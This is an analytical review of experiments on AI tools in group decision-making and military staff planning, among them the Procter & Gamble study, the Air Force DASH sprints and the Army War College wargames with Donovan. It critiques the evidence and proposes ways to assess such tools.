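*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that compared working with a colleague and working with AI. The 791 professionals who took part spent a day on real product problems from their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Half of each group had a tool built on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, and an hour's training in using it. Expert judges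 scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

The researchers measured quality in standard deviations, based on the spread of scores among people working alone without AI. Compared with that group, pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with the tool did about as well as two people without it. Adding the tool to a pair raised its score by about 0.15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People working alone with AI also wrote proposals averaging almost 900 words, more than twice as long as those written alone without it, and the extra length may have impressed the judges.

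AI also changed what people proposed. Research specialists working without AI leaned towards technical solutions and commercial specialists towards market-based ones, but the two groups' proposals were about equally technical when they used it. Dell’Acqua and colleagues see this as a way to break down barriers between departments, and in a company it may well be.

The same effect could mislead a commander in a headquarters. An operations officer working alone with a tool could write a plan that covers bridging, fuel and artillery so evenly that the commander could reasonably assume the whole staff, including the engineer, had contributed. A language model can supply general knowledge about all three subjects, but not what only the engineer knows. An assessor should therefore check who was consulted, because the plan's text will no longer show it.

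The experiment also tested generating ideas separately from choosing among them. Everyone wrote down five ideas, then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for participants with AI. Random picks would be right 20 per cent of the time. The ideas that AI users chose were still better on average, because the tool had raised the quality of the whole list.

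A company benefits overall if its staff choose slightly less well but from a much better list of options. A commander could benefit too, but choosing among courses of action is the commander's own task, and good options from the tool could hide a weakness in making that choice. To measure the options and the choice separately, an assessor can have outside judges rank the candidate plans before the staff compares them, then record how good the plans are and how often the staff chooses the highest-ranked one.

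People who used AI also reported more enthusiasm and less frustration. These feelings would make officers more willing to use a planning tool, but they are weak evidence that the tool improves their planning. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that some disagreement in a team is useful, and that removing it may do harm over time.

### Getting a group to share what it knows

An AI can also help people talk to one another. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with a hidden profile, a task in which members must pool their private facts to find the best option. They recruited 414 people online and put them in groups of three strangers, who chatted by text and chose among three candidates for a university post. Each person had six ratings for every candidate, four that everyone saw and two that only that person saw. Each member's own information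 pointed to a different candidate.

In two thirds of the groups, an LLM followed the chat. Whenever someone posted a message, it scored three actions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for another option as devil's advocate. If the highest score exceeded 70, it sent the corresponding message. The LLM had no access to the ratings or the right answer. Some groups had one shared facilitator whose messages everyone saw, while in others each member had a private one.

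Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) agreed on the right candidate. With a private facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5 per cent), and 26 also did with a shared one. Both differences from the unaided groups were statistically significant.

Even so, the groups left most of their private information unspoken. Between them, the members of each group held six private ratings of the best candidate. Unaided groups mentioned 1.7 of these on average, groups with private facilitators 1.9 and groups with a shared facilitator 2.3. Only the groups with a shared facilitator mentioned significantly more than the unaided groups. However, after adjusting for how much they talked, groups with private facilitators repeated information everyone already had about half as often.

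Some of the improvement may have come from members agreeing more often rather than judging better. The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. A facilitator that only helped two members persuade the third would raise the score whenever the two were right. A brigade staff does not need a unanimous vote, and its commander may learn more from an officer who still disagrees. An assessor who uses this test should record each officer's choice as well as the group's.

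An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), gave a less encouraging result. It was a large, preregistered study that also tested LLM facilitation of hidden-profile tasks. According to Córdova and colleagues, the LLM facilitator could get people to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions, and it did neither significantly better nor worse than a participant asked to facilitate. Neither experiment compared the LLM with a trained facilitator, which is the comparison a headquarters needs because its executive officer is already supposed to draw out quiet members.

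The devil's advocate is the feature most relevant to groupthink, but its separate effect is unknown because Córdova and colleagues always combined it with the summaries and prompts. Two of them had worked on an LLM devil's advocate in 2024, and they count it among the techniques that help groups. Testing the three features separately at the same scale would require one condition for each and one with no help, for a total of 184 groups and 552 people. Researchers would probably need more, since each feature alone is likely to have a smaller effect than all three together.

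Such a devil's advocate also has a practical limit. It can detect that three officers have agreed within two minutes and ask about the near bank, but if the engineer still doesn't mention that the near bank floods, the LLM won't have that information. It may also become tiresome. In an earlier group brainstorming experiment that Córdova and colleagues cite, participants found badly timed prompts from an LLM disruptive.

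### Who knows what

The facilitator in these experiments sent people back to one another, whereas most tools now in headquarters answer the officer who asks. The difference matters for what psychologists call transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that this knowledge lets members send questions to the right person and divide work without duplicating effort. Officers build it partly by asking each other questions. A new intelligence officer who asks a tool about a road, instead of asking the engineer, misses a chance to learn that the engineer spent a year in the area.

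Chen and colleagues also think AI could help by keeping a shared record of the evidence, assumptions and reasons behind a decision. A tool would support transactive memory if it answered a question about bridging and added that the engineer had updated the figures an hour ago. An assessor can test a tool's effect on this memory by asking each officer, before and after several weeks of using it, whom they would consult on ten specific problems. If their answers become less accurate, the staff is losing knowledge of who knows what, which it will need when the network fails.

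None of these experiments varied whether people turned first to the tool or to each other. That would be easy to try with a staff. Half of the planning teams would discuss the problem for 15 minutes before opening the tool, and the rest would open it immediately. Both groups would receive the same private facts, and the assessor would compare how many of those facts reached the final plan.

The order may also affect how varied the plans are, though the evidence on AI and variety is mixed. In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser found that generative AI made individuals' work more creative but made the work as a whole less diverse. But Córdova and colleagues cite research in which prompts from an LLM broadened the range of topics in group brainstorming. The results may differ because a tool that supplies ideas gives many people similar ones, while a prompt makes them think of their own.

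The Procter & Gamble experiment does not establish whether participants working separately had the same ideas. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the gap in quality between the best and worst of a participant's five ideas was about the same with and without AI, but that gap does not measure how similar the ideas were across participants. To test this in military planning, evaluators would give many staffs the same problem and count the plans that differ in substance. The Somalia disaster-relief exercise would be a good exercise to repeat, with half of the officers using an AI tool.

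### What officers say they trust

Researchers run trust experiments either by asking officers for their opinion or by recording what they do. Lushenko (2026) asked for opinions in *AI, trust, and the war room*. In October 2023, senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges took part in a conjoint survey, in which people rate a series of descriptions whose features vary at random. Researchers compare the ratings to estimate how much each feature matters. Every officer read nine accounts of the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in the technology. Lushenko converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

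The number of civilian deaths affected officers' trust most. Average trust fell to 0.47 when the technology caused the most deaths, but stayed above 0.55 at the least favourable level of several other features. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted systems that shared control with people (0.68) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59), and international regulation also raised their trust. Whether China or an ally had the same technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, however good it was.

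The officers rated something closer to a weapon or a battlefield system, though Lushenko presents these findings as evidence about strategic decisions. The descriptions mentioned strikes, intelligence collection and communications on ground, air or space platforms. They also stated how many civilians had died and how many soldiers had been saved, which no officer knows when a tool proposes a plan. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over between levels of war, and invites researchers who disagree to repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

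An assessor could use the same method for planning tools. Officers would first rate descriptions of tools that differ in error rate, time saved, who has tested them and whether they show their sources. They would then work through an exercise using a tool that contains planted errors. If officers who rated source passages as essential never open one during the exercise, their ratings are a poor guide to how officers will use the tool.

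The timing of a trust survey also matters, because trust depends partly on experience. Chen and colleagues cite research on teams in which judgements based on performance quickly replaced early impressions. A survey before fielding records first impressions, so an assessor should repeat it after officers have seen the tool fail.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Most warnings about military AI concern automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is right, and it can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

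Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

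In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, the figures were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

Military training, skill at the task and the timing of the surveys are all possible explanations for the difference. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the model cannot adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which chatbots became widespread.

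The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 to 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That figure needs caution because the analysis seems to include rounds in which correct advice confirmed a cadet's first answer. It covers 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). Since the researchers defined following advice as switching to match it, a cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would count as rejecting it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

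Kahn and colleagues told cadets that some advisers had been extensively tested and that others were still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials with the extensively tested advisers and 4.6 per cent with the others, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The researchers regard this as well-judged trust. It usually would be outside the experiment, but in the experiment the label had no connection to whether the advice was right. A favourable assessment could similarly increase trust in a tool at a headquarters, so the approval should state which tasks the tests covered.

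Evidence of aversion also comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments using a close replica of a military targeting system. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

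People in the experiment treated the two sources differently, but they might still have approved too many bad recommendations from both. It is also unclear whether the extra detail helped, because greater willingness to act on a machine's advice is useful only if the advice is sound. An assessor should therefore add explanations to some correct and some incorrect drafts, and check whether officers get better at distinguishing the two.

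AI advice seems to make little difference in some situations. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed participants simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether they would shoot. Some participants had software that labelled people and objects on screen. The software had no significant effect on their choices, at least in simple scenes where they felt confident about what they could see for themselves.

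A planning staff rarely has that advantage, because nobody can tell from a draft order that the river will rise. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A very good planning tool could therefore be harder to supervise than a mediocre one. To test for this, an evaluator should show the staff a long run of correct drafts before planting the first error.

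### When one model plays the whole team

Some planning tools replace part of the human discussion with a conversation among AI agents. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of simulated discussion. In it, 107 national security experts in 21 teams played a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then played the same game. In each run, one model invented a team of six and wrote all of its dialogue. The test is now mainly of historical interest because current models are several generations more advanced.

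The models' choices partly resembled the experts'. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the human teams did, and GPT-4 chose 8. Their discussions were much less convincing, because the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed. A typical player named a preferred option, listed points for and against it, and responded to the previous speaker only to agree. The players briefly debated only the accuracy of a new AI weapon. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when the instructions stressed that the players had to discuss the problem before agreeing.

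The players' personalities made no significant difference either, even when the researchers described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Writing out the dialogue brought the models' level of aggression closer to that of the human teams, but also made the models choose more actions.

When a single model writes every part, it has every player's information, so no simulated engineer can withhold a fact from the others or surprise them with one. Newer tools may run separate agents with separate data, which could fix this, but an assessor should check this rather than trust the agents' job titles. The assessor can give the logistics agent a fact that contradicts the intelligence agent's report and see whether the disagreement reaches the staff. The assessor can also replace the logistics agent with a second intelligence agent. If the objections stay the same, the staff has been getting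 the same opinion from agents with different job titles.

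## Speed and quality contests between AI and human planners

Most of the evidence from controlled experiments on AI advice comes from students, cadets and company employees. The US Air Force has tested AI tools with people whose work is closer to military command. In 2025 it held three events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), where software teams built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight.

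Each event covered one decision from the Air Force's Transformational Model, a framework that divides battle management into separate decisions so that software can handle them one at a time. In Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, an official explains the name with the example of transforming a tank into a "non-tank", a pile of rubble.

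The DASH plans were much smaller than an army staff's. A DASH course of action (COA) might send a bomber to a target by one of several routes, with the tankers, jammers and reconnaissance it needs. A crew makes such a plan in minutes, whereas Harrell estimated that a division's planners need about two days to make theirs.

### Seven times faster in the first sprint

At the first event, in spring 2025, four companies and a team of Air Force coders built software that lists a crew's options for dealing with something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. The official press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), says American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario without AI, then a similar one with the new tools.

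With the tools, the crews' average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews did alone, produced three times as many valid solutions, and made errors at about the same rate.

The seven-fold gain comes from people working with the software, but the error rate covers only the software's answers. The battle managers may have caught some of its errors or added others, and the Air Force has published no error rate for their final decisions.

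The crews also knew the task better by the time they received the tools, and the second scenario may have been easier. Practice could explain part of the seven-fold change but is unlikely to explain all of it. Price and colleagues avoided this problem in their site-guarding experiment by varying the order of the runs. In Las Vegas, developers also adjusted the tools during the event in response to the crews' comments, so the results come from tools fitted to the people who tested them.

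### Ten plans in eight seconds

In the second event, in summer 2025, six companies and a military team had to choose the best available weapon system for a target. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem.

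An officer who spent ten seconds on each of those 300 options would need 50 minutes to read them all. In practice the officer would look at the first few, so the software's ranking rule would determine much of the decision.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gave a more cautious account that September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him saying that people produced three COAs in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

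Breaking Defense calculates from these figures that the software was 400 times faster per COA, but that counts only the time to generate a plan. To check all ten COAs and still finish within the crew's 16 minutes, an officer could spend at most about 95 seconds on each. An officer who needs just one workable plan can stop at the first one and save a lot of time, but only if they know enough about infrared sensors to recognise a plan that won't work.

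Henley's release describes the software as about as accurate as people. The general's remarks don't necessarily contradict this, because the human plans may have had faults too. The release also mentions a case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were measured as valid, with a projected rise to more than 90 per cent if one change had been made to an algorithm.

### Behind the 97 per cent

At the third event, in September 2025, battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and one from the Air Force's own coders. The tools now had to produce complete courses of action (COAs). Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's COAs were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

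In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the event, added several caveats that change what the comparison can show.

One company's tool scored the 97 per cent, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. A winner's score also tends to exaggerate how good the tool is. If six tools each had a true success rate of 85 per cent and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93 per cent by luck alone. A second contest with new problems would show how much of the winner's lead was luck.

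The winning company had also prepared its data. Participants received about 20 pages of documents before the event, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Ohlund said the company had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use. The comparison omits the time this took. If it took ten hours, and the tool then saved 18 minutes per COA, it would begin to save labour after about 33 COAs. An air operations centre might reach that number quickly, but the data would have to stay the same.

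The human planners were working outside their specialities. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems included investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to work under deliberate time pressure, with unclassified approximations of their usual systems and data. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the software retained all of it.

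Crews would also face unfamiliar problems in a war, so this was a reasonable way to test them. However, it only compares the best tool with people new to a problem, not with an electronic warfare specialist, whom a real headquarters could call.

Weather was also largely missing from the test. The simulation could not fully represent it, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus. The 97 per cent figure is therefore little evidence that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake the general described after the second event, when software overlooked the effect of cloud on a sensor.

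Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who judged the COAs or whether the judges knew which came from software. "Viable" is also a minimum standard, so one viable plan can still be slower, riskier or more wasteful than another.

The gap between the two percentages looks smaller to someone who needs a single plan. If each COA made by people has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, a crew that makes three has an 86 per cent chance of making at least one viable one (1 − 0.52³). A tool that makes ten COAs, each with a 97 per cent chance, still has a 26 per cent chance of including a bad one (1 − 0.97¹⁰). In both cases, someone has to identify which COAs are viable. Both figures would be lower if COAs from the same crew or tool share mistakes, as they probably do.

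Generating COAs is one of 13 steps that the Transformational Model sets out for producing an executable plan. If each step took people 19 minutes, the process would take just over four hours, and saving 18 minutes on one step would shorten it by about 7 per cent. Breaking Defense points out that developers could also build software for the other 12 steps. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

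The result is impressive even with these caveats. In under a minute, a well-prepared tool drafted mostly workable plans for problems that trained people failed to solve about half the time. An assessor would still want to know what happens when those people use the tool.

### People alone, software alone, and both together

Headquarters intend officers to make decisions with the software's help, but a contest between people and software doesn't test that arrangement. A fuller trial would give the same problems to people alone, software alone, and people using the software. Comparing the third group with people alone would show what the software adds, and comparing it with software alone would show what the people add.

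The combined team's result does not follow from the other two. In a hypothetical example, officers review a tool's top recommendation for each problem. They reject one in ten of its good plans and two in three of its bad ones. Whenever they reject a plan, they write their own, which is viable 48 per cent of the time. The table gives the number of viable plans per 100 problems for a strong tool and a weaker one.

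| Who decides | Tool with 97% viable plans | Tool with 70% viable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 48 | 48 |
| Tool alone | 97 | 70 |
| Officers using the tool | 93 | 76 |

With the strong tool, the officers keep about 87 of its 97 good plans and write about 12 replacements, of which between five and six are viable. The same reviewing habits improve the weaker tool's results and slightly worsen the stronger one's. Officers may also reject a tactically valid strike for other reasons, for example because it crosses a border the commander has ruled out.

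People may also refuse to use a tool. The War Zone describes an American test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because the pilot was convinced it would put them in danger. Testing the assistant on its own would not have revealed this problem.

The Air Force collected some of the evidence that a three-way trial would provide. The first event timed people using the tools. The second ended with demonstrations that compared the speed, quantity and quality of people's work with and without software, and an Air Force research unit recorded the operators' performance, workload and teamwork. But the published figures on quality from all three events describe the software's output, so they don't show whether people using the software made better judgements.

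| Event in 2025 | Decision tested | Published result on speed | Published result on quality | Quality of the combined team's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | What a crew could do about a target or unit | Combined team seven times faster | Software's errors on a par with people's | Not published |
| Second | Which weapon system to use | Software under ten seconds | Software's accuracy on a par with people's, with some plans not fully viable | Not published |
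| Third | Complete COA | Software under one minute, people about 19 | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% | Not published |

The closest thing to evidence on the combined team in the third event is a remark by a participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen. In Henley's release, she describes some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, and says they increased her trust in the software. People had to supply the rest, so an assessor would want to know whether they found what was missing and whether they considered a different plan when they already had a nearly finished one.

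### Linking the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the decisions from all three sprints in a larger event called MASH. Each simulation used three tools in sequence, built by different software teams. The first identified possible actions, the second chose the means and the third built the course of action. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six with the tool.

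That result comes from people and software working together, so it is more relevant than a contest between them. But it measures output, and the team had had a week's practice. The developers sat behind the operators and changed the tools in response to their comments, so the software improved while the users gained experience. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that the data analysis was still under way, although Ohlund said early trends showed much faster decisions.

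Checking between tools matters more when they are linked, because each tool builds on the output of the one before. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrects their errors, about 91 per cent of plans will be free of errors. Over 13 steps, the figure falls to about 67 per cent. A trial could measure how many errors people catch at each handover, provided they have time to check.

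*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered another Air Force sprint in the series, held in September. It again compared runs with and without the companies' tools, and software showed operators and developers measurements of the process in real time. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) quotes a researcher who said the event demonstrated that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental capacity, but the release contains no figures.

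Ohlund wants future events to set ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Counting viable plans will be less useful in those events. Judges would have to compare the risks each team accepted and assess whether the team knew it was accepting them.

### Fourteen students against two

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes the most direct test of AI on an army staff's work, a comparison at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, where Weist teaches and Kepley was a student. Fourteen students carried out mission analysis in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two other students built AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform to do the same job.

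One agent read the whole scenario and the relevant doctrine and produced running estimates, tasks, assumptions and risks. A second handled intelligence on the terrain and the enemy. A third acted like an executive officer and combined the others' work into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for judging courses of action. A fourth turned everything into a briefing. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has long since surpassed.

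The 14 students took about five hours, though the times listed for analysis, slides and rehearsal add up to five and a half. The two students took two hours, spending one hour setting up the agents and one generating the products. The gap is much wider in person-hours, at roughly 70 to four.

Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90 per cent without the graphics-heavy slides. The intelligence section scored 30 per cent because the agent could describe a map of obstacles but not draw one. Weist and Kepley found the AI's problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'. A current model could probably draw much better maps, so the low score for graphics is weak evidence about tools available now.

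On Weist and Kepley's scale, 100 per cent means an exact match with the students' products, so an AI briefing that repeated the students' mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. They do not report who gave the ratings or whether that person knew which briefing was which. A better test would be to give an experienced commander both briefings without labels and have the commander try to plan from them.

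The comparison also changed both the size of the team and its use of AI. Two students without AI might have produced a decent briefing in eight hours, and 14 students with AI might have produced an excellent one in three. Adding those two teams would help separate the effects. Even then, with only one team of each kind, differences between the students could still explain the results.

### What the other twelve people were for

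A group of 14 people has 91 possible pairs, compared with one in a group of two. Weist and Kepley did not record what the larger group discussed, so we can't tell how much of the 70 hours was useful argument and how much was waiting.

The AI briefing lacked risk assessments, although identifying risks was among the first agent's duties. Weist and Kepley attribute the missing elements to gaps in the agents' instructions. The agent that compiled the briefing had no access to the original scenario, so it could not work out the risks itself. In a discussion among 14 officers, there is a fair chance that someone would ask what could go wrong. Barton would regard the omission as serious, since he sees the whole process as mainly a way to reduce risk.

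Discussion also gives people knowledge that does not appear in the briefing. After five hours, 14 students had worked on the problem and could argue about it in the next step, course of action (COA) development, compared with only two in the smaller team.

The classroom setting may also have made discussion look less valuable than it is. The students worked from an order, its annexes and the commander's guidance, all of which software can read, so no officer had private information that would emerge only in conversation.

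To measure the value of the discussion without recording every word, an evaluator could change one assumption the next day and time how long each team took, without notes, to identify which parts of the analysis no longer held. If the two students did as well as the 14, that would be strong evidence that a smaller staff could do this step.

Weist and Kepley acknowledge that polished AI output can hide unresolved priorities that a staff would expose "through friction and debate". They argue that human validation reduces this risk and that AI frees officers for more creative work. But validation takes time, and their two hours consist of setup and generation, with no separate time for checking. The experiment did not test whether officers used the saved hours for creative work.

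### Thunderforge's 36 per cent

The largest claim about joint planning concerns Thunderforge, which Scale AI is building under contract for the Defense Innovation Unit. On a promotional page for an eBook, Scale AI offers to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 per cent and promises real-world results from the Pacific and European commands. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item about the eBook, reports a narrower result. It says planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output at least as good as control groups', in independent tests by "a leading defense research organization".

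Only the vendor's account of this test is public. It does not name the organisation, and no report of the test's methods or results has appeared. A test with control groups and a measure of quality could be better evidence than the DASH figures or the staff college comparison, but outsiders cannot check it.

The two versions of the claim also differ in substance. Mission analysis is one of seven planning steps. If it takes 30 per cent of a staff's planning time, finishing it in 36 per cent less time shortens the whole process by about 11 per cent. The phrase "36 per cent faster" is also ambiguous. A five-hour analysis would take 3.2 hours if the time fell by 36 per cent, but about 3.7 hours if the staff's rate of work rose by 36 per cent.

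A report of the test would need to give the number of teams, their size and experience, and how much help they received from the company's engineers. It would also need to state who scored the output and whether the scorers knew which teams had used AI. "Equal or higher quality" could mean that experts judged the documents equally good, or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper aimed at European governments, recognises that good output is not enough. It warns that planning agents can subtly steer judgement, so the danger includes "wrong influence" as well as wrong answers. It calls for testing entire workflows, including with false or incomplete information, but leaves operational evidence to later papers.

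In the same paper, the company says that the main near-term advantage of its planning agents is in wargaming and simulation, rather than in finishing staff work sooner. Faster mission analysis would support that use only if staffs spent the saved time testing their plans. Breaking Defense (2025) likewise reported that the Pentagon was interested in such tools as a way to give everyone at headquarters more time to think. An independent test could give every team the same deadline for the whole planning process, then count how many plans each team war-games and how many it changes as a result.

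## Wargames, staff-college exercises and a field rotation

In a wargame or field exercise, officers have to use the plan they have made. An observer can watch a team discover that its plan won't work and respond, which a count of viable plans does not show. However, these events rarely have a proper comparison group, and most public accounts come from people who ran them or took part.

### A plan without the resources to carry it out

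On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame at the US Army War College. A theatre army is the Army's headquarters for a whole region, in this case the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the wargame.

The organisers had at first discouraged the team from using Donovan because of what they had seen in an earlier game. As soon as the team had permission, it asked the tool for a solution. The team built on Donovan's plan, which looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. About 30 minutes into play, the players realised they could not carry it out. One of them still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the plan stifled the team's creativity, delayed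 necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

The half hour spent on the flawed plan looks like anchoring, and the player's remark looks like automation bias. The two call for different remedies. Checking resources before play began would probably have exposed the flaw, but it would not have helped someone who already knew about the flaw and trusted the tool anyway. The player may instead have been explaining why nobody had checked. A researcher would need to know what the player argued for next to determine which explanation was right.

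Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they could not know how the same officers would have done without Donovan. Unaided teams also become attached to their first idea and run out of fuel, and some take longer than half an hour to notice.

They were also looking for this kind of failure. Two months earlier, in Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, Wilcox and a War College colleague, William Barry, had predicted that people under the stress of combat would tend to accept a machine's solutions. They also argued for a different type of AI that would combine language models with fixed rules. Observers who expect automation bias are more likely to notice and record it, just as a vendor is more likely to notice the time saved. To guard against this, an evaluator can define deference before the game, then have someone with no stake in the result apply the definition to a recording.

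*Neocentaur* also offers a plausible reason for the team's behaviour. Donovan gave the team something to edit, and an operations officer from an Army division told Barry and Wilcox that it is often easier "to edit than create" when a headquarters is short of people or experience.

The earlier game ran for a week in May 2025. According to the US Army War College's *Issue Papers*, it was the first classified wargame focused on theatre-army war plans. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that the game exposed three weaknesses in Donovan. The tool guessed at figures such as movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and could not recall earlier exchanges without careful management.

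Donovan's performance did not improve after these weaknesses were found, because the Pentagon programme that paid for its licences could not fund further development. Current models can pass calculations to ordinary software, which makes the first weakness much easier to fix, but someone still has to pay to connect the two. Trial contracts should therefore set aside money to fix the problems found. The War College planned another game for spring 2026 with the new Western Hemisphere Command, and intended to use it to set standards for evaluating such tools.

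### Taiwan and the missing fuel

In a separate exercise on 1 July 2025, students on the Army's basic course for strategists wrote proposals for how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. None of their proposals mentioned Taiwan, and neither did Donovan's output. The lead facilitator noticed this and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news.

Wilcox and Metcalf point out that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so nothing in the tool's inputs pointed towards it. They conclude that generative AI cannot perform abductive reasoning, which they define as deciding in the face of the unknown. One exercise with a 2024 model cannot support such a general claim. Taiwan is also a poor example of the unknown, because GPT-4o could have discussed it at length. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report anyone asking Donovan what the proposals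 had left out. The exercise better supports the narrower conclusion that a tool working from a staff's own papers may repeat the papers' omissions.

The same exercise also provides some evidence against anchoring, because the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Perhaps they could judge how aggressive the recommendation was because they could read what it proposed, but could not judge a subject it left out.

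In another exercise, on 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 students at the Army's Command and General Staff College wargamed a campaign in the Indo-Pacific, with an AI agent working out the result of each turn. In the sixth turn, the agent identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students planning supplies had not noticed. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by two members of the faculty and four students, treats this as a pivotal moment.

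The fuel shortage followed from facts already in the agent's files, including stocks and rates of use, whereas nobody had put Taiwan into Donovan's. An assessor can test for this difference by deliberately leaving several gaps in a scenario. The tool could find one by calculating from its files and another only from general knowledge. It could not find a third, because only one officer would know the relevant fact. From the results, a commander would learn which kinds of gap the staff still has to find itself.

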